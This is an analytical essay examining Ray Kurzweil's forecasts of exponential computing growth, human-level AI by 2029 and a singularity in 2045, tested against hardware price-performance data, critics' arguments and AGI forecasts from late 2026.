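| Epoch AI, average AI chip sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus compared computers with earlier machines and calculation by hand. He found that growth accelerated substantially around World War II and was then close to 50 percent a year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 49 percent, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. Under Kurzweil's formula, the annual growth rate should have risen considerably between those periods.

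Some statistical work supports Kurzweil. Béla Nagy and colleagues, in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), tested six historical data series on computing, storage and communication, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They rejected constant exponential growth in all six and could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. Nordhaus's finding suggests one reason, which is that a series covering both the slow mechanical era and the electronic era will curve upward even if growth has been steady since the 1940s. The curve would then be a poor guide to the twenty-first century, even though it describes history well.

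Kurzweil also made his forecasts after a period of unusually fast growth. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which growth in instructions per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a factor of ten every 3.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months. Such a spurt is easy to mistake for permanent acceleration. Epoch AI's data show the same pattern over a much shorter period. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then at roughly one doubling a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

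The choice of machines also affects the estimated rate. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the cost of the cheapest 32-bit computing fell tenfold only every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017. Kurzweil's rate for 2005 to 2023 is much faster, but his last data point is a chip built for lower-precision work. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher whose critique of Moore's law Kling summarizes, argued that the data pointed to a doubling time closer to three years than to the popular 18 months. That fits the slow years of the 2010s but looks too pessimistic for the longer record. Tuomi's objection to treating progress as automatic has held up better, given how much more research effort now goes into producing it.

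Kurzweil's newer data no longer show much acceleration either. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* reports a 20-quadrillion-fold gain over 80 years. That is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months, compared with one every 16 months since 2005. In 2001 he stressed that his points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but in the 2024 book, where the chart begins in 1939, he calls the trend a "roughly straight line".

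### What a thousandfold error would cost

Kurzweil's argument that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter becomes weaker without the acceleration. If the brain needs 10¹⁹ cps, the figure he gives for copying a particular person, instead of 10¹⁶, his formula puts the two levels 8.6 years apart, in late 2022 and mid-2031, because doubling times are so short by then.

The delay is 13 years at the 16-month pace of the 2024 book. At Epoch AI's average rate it is 17 years, or between 14 and 23 given the uncertainty in that rate. If growth fell back to the pace AI Impacts measured for 2011 to 2017, the delay would be 30 to 48 years.

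These delays also add to the existing shortfall. If computing power per $1,000 doubled every 16 months from its 2023 level of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps, it would reach 10¹⁹ cps in about 2045, not 2031.

### Does the rest of the economy speed up?

Kurzweil intends the law to cover all technology. In the 2001 essay he estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached at its end reproduces this figure, giving 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Letting the rate rise continuously gives about 14,800. He offers no unit of progress with which to check the doubling rate.

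Productivity, the value of output per unit of work, is an imperfect substitute. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that it grew by 112 percent in the United States between 1950 and 1984 but only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. Computing became much cheaper over the second period without making the economy as a whole grow faster.

The economist John Quiggin, in *Singularity draft review* (2005), noted that cheaper computing could have two very different results. If people mostly use it to do the same things faster, computing becomes almost free and adds less and less to growth. If digital methods take over more and more of the economy, those parts begin to improve as fast as computing does. This had already happened in communications, where he estimated that technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990, at least for what could be digitized.

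Whether cheaper computing raises or lowers total spending on it depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.2, halving the price leads people to buy 2.3 times as much, so spending rises by 15 percent. At 0.8, they buy only 1.7 times as much, and spending falls by 13 percent. Quiggin thought the true value was slightly above one. He suggested that it might stay there because some problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements in accuracy require exponentially more computing.

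This matters for Kurzweil's equations because cheaper computing increases N only if the elasticity is above one. Recent spending supports Kurzweil's view on this point. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly purchases of AI chips rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5 times. The elasticity is harder to infer, because AI also became more useful during those years and buyers were partly betting on future demand.

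Quiggin republished the review twice in 2026, in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* and in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*. In the November version, he asked whether demand for AI would grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centers. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case most of the investment would be lost. But he allowed that if superintelligent agents arrived, AI would grow fast enough to take over the economy.

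## From cheap hardware to human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy hardware as fast as a human brain by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow in 2029, allowing the years in between for software. In the 2001 essay, he writes that even the computing capacity of whole nations of brains would not automatically produce human abilities. He includes artistic talent, creativity, responding appropriately to emotion and physically moving through the world among those abilities, so his target in that essay is broader than conversation.

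### Software copied from the brain

Kurzweil thought the most promising source of software was the brain. Researchers would scan it, work out the algorithms each region uses, improve them and run them on much faster hardware. He considered the task manageable because the brain's design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the part of the genome describing the brain takes up about 100 million bytes once repetitions are removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time.

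Kurzweil's argument about timing relies on additional exponential trends. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument from his 2005 book, the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, databases of scans and brain models were doubling in size about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. He repeated the claim about resolution in a July 2006 talk, according to notes in MIT CSAIL's *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

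These trends do not establish 2029, or any other year, as the date for human-level AI. Ten annual doublings make a scanner a thousand times sharper, but nobody knows how sharp a scan researchers need before they can explain planning or language. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. In an even vaguer forecast from 1999, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he expected people to finish discovering the formulas behind intelligence "in a few more decades".

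The scanning forecast was also too optimistic. Kurzweil expected it to be possible in the 2020s to map every neuron and connection in the human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has some 600,000 times as many. If the largest map doubled every year after 2024, it would cover a human brain in about 2043. Kurzweil's preferred tool for capturing fine detail was blood-cell-sized robots that would scan the brain from inside its capillaries. He did not expect these until around 2030, a year after his date for human-level AI.

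### Software that learns by reading

The 2001 essay also describes a second route, much more briefly. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be able to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s. People could then have them read "all of the world's literature", and the machines would then gather knowledge from the web and share it with one another.

This is much closer to what happened. Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. They can then copy the finished model to any number of machines, an advantage Kurzweil stressed. His date was a little early, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

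Kurzweil had the order of events backwards. He expected engineers to build a system that understood language, partly from detailed models of neurons, and then give it a library of text to read. Language models instead acquired most of their understanding from the text itself. Their artificial neurons are a drastic simplification of real ones, and The New Republic traces the basic design to ideas from the 1950s and 1960s, long before the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on.

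A contributor to *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, a feature about Kurzweil's 2005 book, argued that Kurzweil was too conservative because AI built without copying the brain would arrive well before anyone could scan individual neurons.

### Is understanding the brain getting harder?

The best-known attack on the software argument appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote that brain science runs into a "complexity brake", in which each advance reveals more variation that researchers then have to explain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the more researchers learn about the brain's wiring, the harder it becomes to understand.

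AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out the rest of the case. Software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They rejected duplication because a scan shows only structure. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. They rejected building from scratch because AI research seemed far from success and was not visibly accelerating.

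In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. He repeated that the genome is too small to specify a separate design for every circuit, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also cited software that had improved faster than hardware. On one production-planning problem, better algorithms had produced a 43,000-fold speedup in 15 years, compared with about a thousandfold from faster processors.

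The genome argument shows a limit on how much information the brain's original design contains, but a short program can behave in ways that take decades to understand. Kurzweil himself estimated that a brain's interaction with the world increases its complexity more than ten million times. The production-planning example is stronger evidence that software can improve quickly, but there researchers already knew exactly what problem they were solving.

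AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that Allen and Greaves had not offered enough evidence to settle the matter, and that settling it would require comparable measures of progress in neuroscience and AI. Much of the dispute has since become irrelevant to the 2029 prediction. Neuroscience may well have a complexity brake, but language models were built from scratch, the approach that Allen and Greaves dismissed most quickly.

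### Does the brain's computing speed predict anything?

In *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a more basic difficulty, the gap between having powerful hardware and having intelligence. Kurzweil accepts that the gap exists, but they disagree about whether he had good reason to expect researchers to close it on time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, goes further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) and rejects using the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The essay is a series of imaginary debates, beginning with one against Moravec. It mentions Kurzweil only in passing, as someone who repeated Moravec's idea with a larger number. Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching one quantity reveals little about when their abilities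 will match. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive in the year someone builds a 20-watt computer.

The objection does not imply a later date. Much of the essay is about Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, which was also based on comparisons with biology. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected her method and expected AI sooner.

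Energy is a poor comparison in one respect, because computing speed is much more closely tied to what AI can do. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of people working on AI software has grown by only a few. He therefore thinks hardware explains more of the progress, partly because faster machines let researchers run more experiments and find methods that work only at large scale.

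Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, describes tests with chess programs that show why this still does not produce a date. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing than the winner did, while a team with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less money, which makes hardware look much more important. But the old programs could not have reached the 2015 standard of play on any realistic amount of hardware, so by that measure software mattered more.

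A third commenter, Gwern Branwen, suggests that serious research on a method can begin only after the computing it needs becomes affordable, and that results then take some years. This is a better reason than Kurzweil's brain scans to expect software about a decade after hardware. But the length of the delay is still a guess, and the argument depends on what laboratories can afford, not on the price of a personal computer.

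### Running a mind and training one

Kurzweil thinks a computer needs a speed of 10¹⁶ cps to *run* a human-level mind. A newborn's brain runs at roughly that speed but can't do very much. An AI also needs training, and the compute required for that is measured in total calculations.

A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁶ cps, that person's brain has performed:

10¹⁶ calculations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁵ calculations

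A $1,000 computer that matched the brain would therefore need 32 years to do as much computing as a 32-year-old's brain has done. Developers avoid the wait by using many chips at once. Doing the same amount of computing in 100 days would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ cps. Chips with that peak speed, counting 8-bit operations, cost less than $7 million at the average price-performance Epoch AI measured for the end of 2025. The actual cost would be higher because chips do not run at peak speed and need a data center.

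AI developers have already used well over 10²⁵ operations to train a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. If Kurzweil's brain estimate is right, training Grok 4 took about as much computation as a human brain does in 50 lifetimes. Language models also read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so they appear to learn less efficiently than people do. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because evolution shaped the human brain before it began to learn.

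Kurzweil's $1,000 computer has little bearing on when the first human-level AI appears, because a laboratory needs only one machine large enough to train it and can pay millions or billions of dollars for that machine. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, a decade before personal computers would. The price of a personal computer matters more for how many people can use human-level AI once it exists.

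### The 2029 date in late 2026

Kurzweil's date looked radical for most of the time he defended it. He recalls in Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics* that the consensus at a 2006 conference was that human-level AI was 50 years away, while he predicted 23. By the time of a later conference at Asilomar, experts were predicting 20 or 30 years and he was predicting 13.

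Several prominent forecasts from late 2026 are now earlier than his, though they concern different things:

- The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.
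- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg (November 2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of mental work most people can do, a much lower standard than beating top experts.
- Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's other best-known founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His estimate runs from late 2028 to late 2029, almost exactly Kurzweil's date.

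Current systems are very uneven by the broad standard of the 2001 essay. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1991. Physical skill is further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis found that the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid. A forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is now quite ordinary if it means mental work, but less secure if it includes everything a person can do with a body.

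### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on a narrower version of the forecast. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that "By 2029 no computer – or 'machine intelligence' – will have passed the Turing Test". The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

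In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor explains that judges communicate with the computer and the people only by text and may raise any subject within human experience. Under the rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports a much shorter test. Each judge chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one was human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

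The result satisfies a common definition of the Turing test but not the terms of the bet. Two hours give a judge time to look for contradictions, return to earlier answers and set unfamiliar problems. An AI can also give itself away by knowing too much or answering too fast. The New Republic notes that AI already has to play dumb to seem human, so success would depend partly on acting ability. Kurzweil needs one successful session before the bet ends in 2029.

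### The 2045 calculation

For the singularity, Kurzweil returns to hardware. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases:

10¹⁷ cps × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ cps of new computing a year

That equals the combined capacity of all human brains, assuming 10¹⁶ cps per brain and a population rounded up to ten billion. Kurzweil does not call this a singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. But he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s. The same annual spending would then buy 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

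Between these two points, the computing that $1,000 buys has to grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. If the first point is 2032 and the second is 2045, it has to double every five months. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of about ten months in 2032 and eight in 2045. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the same book, gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps.

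His newer data make a much larger difference. The last row of this table is a recalculation that Kurzweil did not publish. It starts from 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000 in 2023, doubles that every 16 months and keeps his $1 trillion of annual spending.

| Basis for 2045 | cps per $1,000 | New computing per year | Compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the 2005 book | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ cps | 1 billion times |
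| Kurzweil's formula | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10³³ cps | 24 million times |
| His 2023 level and 16-month doubling | 9 × 10¹⁸ | About 10²⁸ cps | About 100 times |

If each brain needs only 10¹⁴ cps, as Kurzweil now estimates, the last figure becomes about 10,000 times all human brains, still far short of a billion times. At the same pace, annual output would reach 10³⁵ cps in about 2076. Kurzweil's milestone for the early 2030s comes only a few years late, so most of the error is in the billionfold increase he expected after that.

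Spending could grow too. At the end of 2025, purchases of AI chips were adding about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second a year, judging by Epoch AI's figures for sales and price-performance. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates the growth in these additions since 2024. If that growth continued, annual additions would match all human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each in about 2034, close to Kurzweil's schedule. In 2045 they would still be about 50,000 times smaller than 10³⁵. Reaching even that level would require annual spending of roughly $5 quadrillion, around 40 times current world economic output, unless price-performance began to improve much faster.

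AI Impacts raises two objections that apply whatever the growth rate. One is that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with all existing brains, when he should count all the computers in use. The error is small. If output doubles every 16 months and no machine ever wears out, the total is about two and a half times the latest year's production, so any threshold would be reached less than two years earlier.

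The other objection is more serious. AI Impacts sees no reason why a profound disruption should wait until machines have a billion times humanity's computing power, or why matching humanity in the early 2030s should not be enough. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil explained that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see. The metaphor is reasonable, but it does not explain the choice of a factor of a billion, because seeing ahead becomes harder gradually.

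The calculation also treats a billion times the computing as a billion times the intelligence. In tests discussed under Yudkowsky's essay, however, a chess program needed exponentially more computing to keep improving its playing strength at a steady rate. If other kinds of thinking behave similarly, 10³⁵ cps would bring far less than a billionfold gain in intelligence.

### Kurzweil's wider record

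Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy in support of the two dates. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009, most of them from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged 86 percent correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to rate the book's predictions for 2009, and their assessment was much more mixed than Kurzweil's. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half of them false.
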